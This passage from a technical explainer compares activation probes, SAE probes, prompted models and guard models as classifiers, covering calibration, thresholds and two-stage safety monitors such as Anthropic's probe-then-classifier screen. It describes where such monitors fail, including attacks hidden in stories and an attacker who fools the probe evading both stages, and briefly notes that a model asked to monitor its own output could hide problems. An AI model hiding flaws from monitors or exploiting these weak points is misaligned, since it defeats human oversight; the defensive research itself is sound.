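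10 × (1,000 + 30) = 10,300 tokens

If it comes last, the model can process the conversation once and then each question:

1,000 + 10 × 30 = 1,300 tokens

Putting the question only after the conversation worked almost as well as putting it both before and after. A company that already runs the model to write replies must still run a second pass, because the method rewrites the conversation as quoted text. A clinic that runs a model only to feed its probe needs just one pass, and a single question adds only 3% to that computation.

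When a model monitors its own output, asking it a question could also lead it to hide problems in that output. A plain probe adds no such question.

### Artificial data with known features

When an SAE probe fails on real text, the SAE may be poor or the label may not match any feature in the model. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) removes this ambiguity by constructing artificial hidden states. Each has 768 coordinates and is a weighted sum of about 34 active features out of 16,384. Some features tend to occur together. Others appear only when a broader feature does, just as "golden retriever" implies "dog".

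Logistic regression probes for the 4,096 most common features had a mean F1 of 0.97, while the best SAE design peaked at about 0.88. The SAE figure comes from matching each latent to its closest feature and counting any activity as a detection, without training a classifier on labels. A trained probe on several latents could do better. The SAEs also had only 4,096 latents for the 16,384 features, a deliberate choice to imitate real SAEs, which have too few latents to capture everything a language model represents.

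The result is still informative about SAEs because every feature here is a straight direction, and no SAE design recovered them all cleanly. Defenders of SAEs can explain failures on language models by saying that real features may not be straight directions, but that explanation doesn't apply here.

Linear probes also have a weakness, which Barin-Pacela and colleagues showed by testing them on new combinations of familiar features. Suppose that in the clinic's training messages, chest pain always comes with breathlessness, but breathlessness sometimes comes with a rash and no chest pain. A probe for chest pain can then learn to rely partly on breathlessness, so it may miss chest pain in a message that also mentions a rash but not breathlessness.

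On artificial data of this kind with up to 500 features, linear probes classified about 83% of new combinations correctly. SAE latents gave no consistent improvement over the raw hidden states. A slower method called sparse coding reached about 92%. Like an SAE, it represents a hidden state as a sum of a few vectors, but it searches for the best combination for each hidden state instead of using a trained encoder. It reached 97% when given the true feature vectors, so the task was solvable.

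The SAEs failed mainly because they had learned the wrong vectors. Replacing an SAE's encoder with the slower search, while keeping its vectors, hardly helped. Sparse coding also learned poor vectors at larger scales, such as with 5,000 features.

Linear probes may have done so much better in *SynthSAEBench* partly because its features interfered less with each other. If k equally strong features are active and point in random directions in d dimensions, the others add an error to the reading of any one feature of roughly √(k/d) of its strength. That is √(34/768), or 0.21, in *SynthSAEBench*, and √(10/47), or 0.46, in one of Barin-Pacela and colleagues' setups. Another possible reason is that *SynthSAEBench* didn't withhold any combinations of features from training.

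Nobody has yet run the combination test on real text, because no public benchmark holds back known combinations of concepts. On the team's eight same-source tasks with Gemma-2-2B, sparse coding averaged 95.8% and linear probes averaged 95.6%. That 0.2-point gain would rarely justify using the slower method.

### A misleading measure of SAE quality

Developers often judge an SAE by how much of the variance in the hidden states it reproduces. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (November 2026) shows that an SAE can score well on this measure while reproducing little more than a single direction. This happens because, in many models, a few tokens have enormous values that put most of the variance along that direction.

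In Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAEs explained 99.96% of the variance overall but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. Because that variance is only about 0.11% of the total, missing a third of it lowers the overall score by just 0.04 percentage points. Yet it may contain most of what distinguishes one text from another.

SAEs trained from different seeds also used different latents to reproduce the dominant direction. In five of the ten models, about 44 to 48 of the 50 latents whose removal hurt the model most had no match in a second SAE trained from another seed. Of 50 latents chosen at random, 19 to 27 had no match. Removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back afterwards made the most important latents much more stable.

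This flaw probably doesn't explain why SAE probes trail linear ones. The correction changed the average accuracy of 20-latent probes by less than one percentage point in every model tested. The DeepMind study and most of the 113-task comparison also used Gemma 2 models, whose published SAEs barely show the problem. The flaw matters more to someone who wants to explain a probe by naming its latents. Even with the correction, a third to a half of all latents had no match in another training run, so retraining the SAE could change the explanation.

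### What the negative results show

Smith and colleagues list several possible reasons for their result. The SAE may have missed or blurred the relevant features. "Harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few features. Or the SAE may represent spurious features just as well as real ones, so limiting the number of latents would not protect against them. Partly because of these results, the team made basic research on SAEs a lower priority.

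In 2025, Neel Nanda, who worked on both the DeepMind study and the 113-task comparison, debated that conclusion with Samuel Marks, who had earlier run the experiments on exclusive-ors. Marks copied their exchange into the comments on the DeepMind post.

Nanda said that researchers had hoped SAEs would reveal features nobody had thought to look for, represent them crisply, and break a hidden state down completely. He thought the DeepMind experiment tested the last two hopes, because a crisp and complete breakdown should have produced better probes for unfamiliar text. He would have been content with SAE probes that came close to linear ones, but he took a large gap as a sign that the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts. Even if harmful intent isn't a real concept inside the model, the result still counts against SAEs as a practical tool, because people need to detect harmful intent.

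He also stressed that this experiment was only one reason he changed his mind. SAEs had done worse than hoped on other tasks, such as removing knowledge from models, and had known defects, including missing features. Their successes seemed narrow or were cases of discovery, and he thought successes would have been easier to find if the method were as good as people had hoped.

Marks replied that the experiment tests whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, not whether SAEs represent concepts crisply or completely. Even a perfect SAE, he argued, might not give sparse probes that generalise better than ordinary ones. He valued the negative result but thought it counted against interpretability more broadly, in a setting where he saw little reason to expect interpretability to help.

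By the same reasoning, he argued that when a simple baseline solves a task as well as an SAE, researchers should conclude that the task needed less interpretability than they had thought. He counts a linear probe as such a baseline if it is used only as a classifier and nobody examines its direction.

Marks thought a fair test would let people use their understanding of the latents. His team had worked with a classifier that predicted professions from short biographies, using training data in which profession was correlated with gender. They removed latents related to gender, which required no labelled examples that separated gender from profession. He acknowledged that deleting gendered words from the text had since turned out to work well too, which made him less confident that the method would succeed on harder problems. Another commenter doubted that labelled examples separating the two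 attributes would often be impossible to collect, given that interpretability also takes effort.

The reconstruction experiment supports part of Nanda's case. A linear probe on the full reconstruction isn't restricted to a few concepts, so Marks's objection to sparse probes doesn't apply to it, yet it still lost 0.04 to 0.05 on new sources. Those SAEs are therefore at least partly at fault. But neither that result nor *SynthSAEBench* can refute Marks's claim about a perfect SAE, since nobody has one to test. In the 113-task study, the closest thing to Marks's preferred test was removing latents that looked irrelevant, which helped on two tasks and hurt on a third.

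### When to try an SAE probe

Someone who only needs a classifier doesn't have to settle that argument. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) reviewed 138 studies in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* and advise starting with a well-tuned probe on the original hidden states when the label is already known. They point out that Gallifant's and Kantamneni's teams both pooled latents over tokens, so pooling alone can't explain why the two teams disagree. Finding the cause would take experiments with the same model, data, choice of latents and classifier.

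An SAE probe is worth adding to the comparison in a few situations:

- **A suitable SAE already exists, or many labels will share one.** Training one can be expensive. OpenAI's SAE for GPT-4o took 136 billion tokens, plus 7.7 billion for fine-tuning.
- **The training texts are synthetic and the real ones look very different**, especially if many aren't in English. This is the Rakuten case, and it still rests on one company's results.
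- **The builder knows of a shortcut but can't collect examples that break it.** Someone can then read the latents and remove the ones that follow the shortcut, though a few labelled texts from a new source are still necessary to check the result.
- **The builder also wants to look for faults in the data.** For this, the SAE can come from a different language model, because the faults are in the texts.

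The comparison should give both probes the same tokens, labels and amount of tuning, and it should include an attention probe and a test on text from a new source. If there is enough data to fine-tune a small language model such as DeBERTa, the comparison should also include one, since DeBERTa did at least as well as the SAE probe on Rakuten's messages.

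## Setting the threshold and comparing a probe with other classifiers

Suppose that a service receives a million texts, of which 100, or 1 in 10,000, are harmful. A probe with a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 1% catches 95 of them. It also flags 1% of the other 999,900, which makes 9,999 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. The share of alarms that are real is the probe's precision:

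precision = r·π / (r·π + f·(1 − π))

where r is the recall, f the false positive rate and π the share of texts that are positive. A false positive rate of 0.1% still gives about 1,000 false alarms and a precision of 8.7%. For half the alarms to be real, the rate has to fall to about 0.01%.

The original probe would have a precision of 99% on a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless texts, so precision and F1 from balanced tests are a poor guide to performance on real traffic. A probe with a high AUROC can also fail at low false positive rates. If 1% of harmless texts score higher than every harmful text and the ranking is otherwise perfect, the AUROC is 0.99, but no threshold with a false positive rate below 1% catches any harmful texts.

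Measuring such low rates takes a lot of harmless text. If a probe flags none of 1,000 harmless texts, its true false positive rate could still be as high as 0.3%. Ordinary traffic can supply the texts without labels, because nearly all of it is harmless. In 100,000 random texts, about ten would be harmful, so a threshold that flags the 100 highest-scoring texts has a false positive rate between 0.09% and 0.1%. If the threshold flags only the top ten, someone has to read them to measure the rate, since all ten could be harmful.

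### Calibration

A probe is calibrated if about 80% of the texts that score near 0.8 are positive, and likewise for other scores. The usual measure is expected calibration error, the average gap between the score and the share of positives. MLP probes did badly on this measure.

Mishra and colleagues found a mean calibration error of 0.341 for their probes of medical answers, whereas values below 0.05 generally count as good. This is likely because the hidden states had more coordinates than there were training texts, so the probes could fit the training labels perfectly, which pushes scores towards 0 and 1. Most of the prompted and fine-tuned language models used as classifiers in *Detecting high stakes interactions with activation probes* were also poorly calibrated.

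Platt scaling corrects the scores by fitting two numbers, a and b, to labelled texts that the probe didn't train on. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) uses this form:

corrected p = sigmoid(a · log(p / (1 − p)) + b)

A score of 0.95 has log-odds of 2.94. With a = 0.5 and b = −0.5, the corrected log-odds are 0.5 × 2.94 − 0.5 = 0.97, which gives a corrected score of 0.73. If the scores are already calibrated, a = 1 and b = 0, and the correction leaves them unchanged.

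If the scores separate a small calibration set perfectly, *a* grows without limit, as an unpenalised probe's weights do. As a remedy, *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) replaces the label 1 with (N₊ + 1)/(N₊ + 2) and the label 0 with 1/(N₋ + 2), where N₊ and N₋ are the numbers of positives and negatives. With ten positives, the target for a positive text is 0.92 instead of 1.

Isotonic regression fits a rising step function instead of a smooth curve. It can correct more kinds of error but needs more data. Mishra and colleagues had only about 100 texts to fit each correction. Their mean calibration error fell to 0.135 with Platt scaling and to 0.234 with isotonic regression, both still well above 0.05.

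Platt scaling with a positive slope keeps the scores in the same order, so it can't improve the AUROC. It also doesn't change which texts a service flags if the service sets its threshold to flag a fixed share of a reference sample. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) found that Platt scaling left every decision unchanged under such a rule for image models. With a fixed cut-off of 0.9, the scaling lowered the error rate among accepted images from 7.9% to 5.4% in one comparison. Calibration therefore matters when someone compares a score with a fixed number or reads it as a probability.

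### Correcting for the true share of positives

Developers often train probes on balanced classes even when positives are rare in use. Cunningham and colleagues (2025) trained probes on about 70,000 prompts, half of them harmful, although they assume that harmful prompts are a negligible share of real traffic. A probe trained this way behaves as if half of all texts were positive, as does a probe trained with balanced class weights.

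Bayes' rule gives the correction. The odds that a text is positive are the prior odds multiplied by the strength of the evidence in the text, and only the prior odds differ between training and use. If the share of positives is π₀ in training and π₁ in use, then

odds in use = p/(1 − p) × [π₁/(1 − π₁)] / [π₀/(1 − π₀)]

and the corrected probability is odds/(1 + odds). Take a text with p = 0.99 from a probe trained on balanced classes, in traffic where 1 text in 10,000 is harmful. The corrected odds are

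99 × (1/9,999) / 1 = 0.0099

so the chance that the text is harmful is just under 1%. It would need a p of 0.9999 to be as likely harmful as not.

On the log-odds scale, this correction subtracts 9.2 from every score, so the builder can apply it once by subtracting 9.2 from the probe's constant. It assumes that p was well calibrated on the training mix and that the texts in each class are similar in training and in use. The second assumption fails if, for example, the harmless training texts were all chosen to resemble attacks. If a random sample of real traffic contains enough labelled positives, the builder can avoid the second assumption by fitting Platt scaling to that sample.

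### Choosing the threshold by weighted error

If the probabilities are trustworthy, the service should flag a text when its odds of being positive exceed the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a miss. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, it should flag any text with odds above 1/1,000. For the balanced probe and the traffic above, that means an uncorrected p above 0.91.

Weighted error doesn't require calibrated scores. The builder tries many thresholds on labelled validation texts and keeps the one with the lowest weighted average of the error rates. In their study of cyberattack requests, Kramár and colleagues gave a weight of 50 to false alarms on everyday traffic, 5 to missed attacks and 2 to false alarms on harmless texts about security. Their published test errors match a calculation that first averages the rates within each of these groups. For Gemini 2.5 Flash,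 prompted to classify, the averages were 0.5%, 11.5% and 16.9%, which gives

(50 × 0.5 + 5 × 11.5 + 2 × 16.9) / 57 = 2.04%

These weights apply to error rates, so how much a single missed attack counts relative to a single false alarm depends on how rare attacks are. One extra percentage point of false alarms on everyday traffic counts as much as ten extra points of missed attacks. In a million texts with 100 attacks, that means about 10,000 false alarms count as much as ten missed attacks, so one miss counts as much as about 1,000 false alarms. If one text in 100 were an attack, one miss would count as much as only about ten false alarms.

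The next table applies two sets of weights to an invented probe with one group of harmless texts and one group of attacks.

| Threshold | False alarms | Missed attacks | Error with weights 50 and 5 | Error with weights 50 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.0% | 3% | 2.09% | 2.02% |
| 0.6 | 0.5% | 8% | **1.18%** | 0.65% |
| 0.9 | 0.1% | 20% | 1.91% | **0.49%** |

The weights can also decide which classifier has the lower error. With a weight of 5 for missed attacks, Flash had a lower error than the rolling attention probe, 2.04% against 2.64%. When Kramár and colleagues used a weight of 1, the probe had the lower error, 0.88% against 1.32%. They chose a new threshold for the probe to suit the new weights, but Flash has no threshold to adjust because it answers only yes or no. At the new threshold, the probe missed 70% of the attacks hidden in stories, up from 42%.

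Testing a threshold on the texts used to choose it also overstates its performance. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* addresses this by using ten-fold cross-validation to choose and test the threshold. But a threshold chosen this way may still perform worse on texts from a different source. Mishra and colleagues found that the best threshold changed when they rewrote the same medical facts in another style. Tsatsos advises anyone who deploys a probe to recalibrate it and measure its false positive rate on their own data.

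### Probes against a large prompted model

A large model that answers a question about each text needs no training, so it is an obvious alternative to a probe. *Improving text classification* (Buckmann and Hill, 2025), a Bank of England working paper, compared the two on 17 tasks, such as recognising spam, irony and the policy stance of central bankers. Buckmann and Hill put each sentence inside a question about its class, then fitted logistic regression with an L2 penalty to the final hidden state of Llama 2 7B, in a version small enough to run on an ordinary computer.

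| Classifier | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, asked directly | 0.62 |
| GPT-4, asked directly | 0.77 |
| Probe on Llama 2 7B, 10 examples | 0.69 |
| Probe on Llama 2 7B, 30 examples | 0.75 |
| Probe on Llama 2 7B, 100 examples | 0.80 |
| Probe on Llama 2 7B, 400 examples | 0.83 |

The averages somewhat overstate the probe's advantage. With 100 examples, the probe was ahead on only six of the 17 tasks, but some of its leads were very large, such as 0.97 against 0.72 on clickbait. A probe learns from labelled examples how a dataset separates its classes, while a prompted model has to infer this from the question. When Buckmann and Hill repeatedly drew samples of up to 400 texts, the probe was reliably better on seven tasks and GPT-4 on three.

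The question in the prompt helped the probe. In two tasks where Buckmann and Hill varied the wording, prompts with little or no instruction lowered accuracy by 0.1 to 0.2 when training examples were few. Logistic regression on two standard sentence-embedding models, which are built to turn a text into a single vector, reached only 0.73 and 0.75 with 100 examples.

Buckmann and Hill also point out that a prompted model saves less labelling than it seems to, because someone has to label texts to check its answers. With 100 labelled texts, the 95% interval around an accuracy of 0.75 is still 0.18 wide, and those labels are already enough to train a competitive probe. However, the probes were trained and tested on the same datasets, and the GPT-4 results date from late 2023. Current models would probably do better when prompted, and their hidden states might also be better.

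### The high-stakes comparison

*Detecting high stakes interactions with activation probes* tested probes under harder conditions, training them on synthetic texts and testing them on six datasets from other sources. The table compares its attention probe with prompted models. Computation is measured in arithmetic operations per token. The probe's figure excludes the computation for Llama-3.3-70B itself, which the study assumes is already running.

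| Classifier | Mean AUROC | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Attention probe on Llama-3.3-70B | 0.916 | 16 thousand |
| Prompted Llama-3.2-1B | 0.766 | 2 billion |
| Prompted Llama-3.1-8B | 0.877 or 0.916 | 16 billion |
| Prompted Gemma-3-12B | 0.908 | 24 billion |
| Prompted Gemma-3-27B | 0.945 | 55 billion |
| Prompted Llama-3.3-70B | 0.929 or 0.970 | 140 billion |

The paper gives two different figures for two of the models without explaining why. With either figure, the probe performs roughly as well as prompted models of 8 to 12 billion parameters and worse than the largest ones, while using about a millionth of the compute of the 8-billion-parameter model. After fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B did better than the probe but Gemma-3-12B did worse, perhaps because the team had tuned Gemma's settings less thoroughly.

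At a false positive rate of 1%, the probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations and the best language model caught 55%. The team concludes that neither probes nor most of the language models could work alone where false alarms affect users directly. In some hand-written examples, a single word caused the probe to misclassify a message. It flagged a message about collecting a food delivery through the emergency exit, and stopped flagging it when the team deleted "emergency".

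Adding labelled conversations from the test sources to the probe's training data made it outperform every prompted model. The study didn't fine-tune the language models on the same conversations, which might have improved them as much. GPT-4o also labelled both the training and test data, which favours any classifier that learns from examples how GPT-4o labels high stakes.

### Guard models and refusals

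Guard models are language models trained to recognise harmful content. In *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026), an MLP probe with 12.6 million parameters, reading an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, had an F1 of 82.7% on BeaverTails, a collection of harmful and harmless exchanges. This was below the scores of two 7-billion-parameter guard models, WildGuard (84.4%) and MD-Judge (86.7%), but above that of LlamaGuard2 (71.8%). Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Safety From Within* that their detector, SIREN, beat the best open guard models on several benchmarks with 250 times fewer trainable parameters. SIREN uses linear probes to select informative neurons from many layers and combines them.

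Comparing classifiers by F1 can hide large differences in how many false alarms they raise. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) instead compares them at the same false alarm rate. Its linear probes caught between 25% and 48% of harmful cases, depending on the token they read and their training, while Llama Guard 3 caught 40%. The paper also counts the model's own refusals as alarms, which requires no extra computation. The probes ranged from 7 percentage points worse than this baseline to 10 points better. A builder should therefore check whether a probe for harmful requests catches any that the model wouldn't have refused anyway.

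In the Gemini study, the prompted models and the probe made different mistakes. Flash missed 21% of the attacks hidden in stories, compared with 42% for the rolling attention probe. But it missed 8.7% of known jailbreaks, compared with the probe's 2.4%, and flagged twice as many harmless short questions about security as the probe did. The cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had an overall error of 3.7%, higher than the probe's, mainly because it missed 55% of long attacks.

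Another option is to retrain a copy of part of the main model. Cunningham and colleagues kept the main model unchanged and trained a separate copy of its final layer to recognise requests about biological weapons. This copy used an illustrative 4% of the main model's computation and did slightly better than a separate classifier that used 25%. Retraining more layers, up to 16, brought no clear improvement. The team's better probes did worse than both the retrained layer and that classifier, and a mean-pooled probe did worse than even the smallest dedicated classifier, which used 0.6%. The attacks in this test were aimed at other classifiers, so the ranking might change if attackers targeted these.

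### Passing uncertain texts to a language model

A service can also combine the two by letting the probe decide the easy cases and a language model the rest. Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂:

- If the probe's score is at or below τ₁, the text counts as harmless.
- If the score is at or above τ₂, the text counts as an attack.
- If the score is between them, the language model decides.

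The combination can be more accurate than either classifier alone. Suppose that a probe is right about 99% of the texts with extreme scores but only 60% of the 8% in between, and that a language model is right about 97% of both. The probe alone is right 95.9% of the time and the language model 97%. Together, they are right

0.92 × 99% + 0.08 × 97% = 98.8%

of the time, and the language model reads only 8% of the texts.

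In the Gemini study, passing about 8% of texts from the probe to Flash gave a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone, although an appendix gives the share as about 3%. Even a combination of the two that cost about a fiftieth as much as Flash alone was better than it. Flash was a better second stage than the more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro at every cost level.

The evidence for higher accuracy is weaker than for lower cost. The error bars are wide and overlap for most combinations. The team also compared the combinations on the test data, so the lowest reported error is probably slightly too low.

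The high-stakes study sent the texts whose probe scores were closest to the median to a second classifier and averaged the two scores. Running a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 40% of the texts in this way gave the same AUROC as using that model on all of them. Combining the probe with a prompted Llama-3.3-70B saved computation but didn't beat the large model's best result. A weak second classifier can make the results worse than the probe's own, and a prompted Gemma-3-1B made them much worse.

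The median works in that study because half of the test texts are positive, so the uncertain ones lie near the middle of the ranking. If 1 text in 10,000 is harmful, the texts near the median are clearly harmless, and a service that followed this rule would send those to its language model instead of the uncertain ones. The team doesn't recommend the rule for real deployments.

### Anthropic's two-stage system

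Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a system that screens conversations with Claude for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It uses one threshold for passing exchanges on, and the probe never blocks anything by itself. A classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 examines whatever the probe passes on, and the final score combines both:

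final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

These are scores before the sigmoid. The errors of the probe and the classifier overlap less than those of two fine-tuned classifiers, which helps explain why combining the probe with the classifier works well.

The probe reads every layer and scores the exchange while Claude is still writing, but each training label covers a whole exchange. Two replies may begin with the same harmless paragraph before one turns to weapons, and ordinary training would push the probe towards a probability of 0.5 on that paragraph. To reduce this effect, the team averages the scores over 16 tokens and weights the loss at each position by the exponential of that average. If a position in the harmless opening averages −4 and a later one averages +3, the later one gets 99.9% of their combined weight. A confident false alarm in a harmless exchange also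 gets a large weight, so training discourages it.

The cost of a two-stage system is

total cost = cost of first stage + f × cost of second stage

where f is the share of texts passed on. Anthropic's previous design used a small language model as the first stage, at about a third of the second stage's cost, and passed on about 10% of traffic. Its total was 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the cost of running the second stage on everything. The probe costs almost nothing and passes on 5.5%, for a total of about 0.055. That is an eightfold saving, as the team reports. Anthropic puts the whole system's cost at roughly 1% of extra computation when it guards Claude Opus 4.

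The next table compares four generations of the system. Testers tried to find attacks that would get detailed answers to most of a set of dangerous questions.

| System | Relative cost | Serious attacks found per 1,000 attempts | Real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and replies | 100 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
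| Small language model, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The evidence for the saving is much stronger than the evidence for the gain in security. The rate in the last row is based on a single successful attack in about 198,000 attempts. If attempts are independent, that result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand, a range that includes the rates of all three earlier systems. The probe alone also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the fine-tuned classifiers did.

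A second stage greatly reduces false alarms when harmful texts are rare. Suppose that in the million texts from the start of this section, a probe passes on 98% of the harmful texts and 5% of the harmless ones. If the second-stage classifier then flags 95% of the harmful texts it receives and 1% of the harmless ones, the service gets 93 real alarms and about 500 false ones, compared with 95 and 9,999 for the single probe. The real number of false alarms would probably be higher, because the harmless texts that the probe passes on are the ones that most resemble harmful texts. The second stage also never receives the attacks that the probe misses, so an attacker who learns to fool the probe evades both stages.
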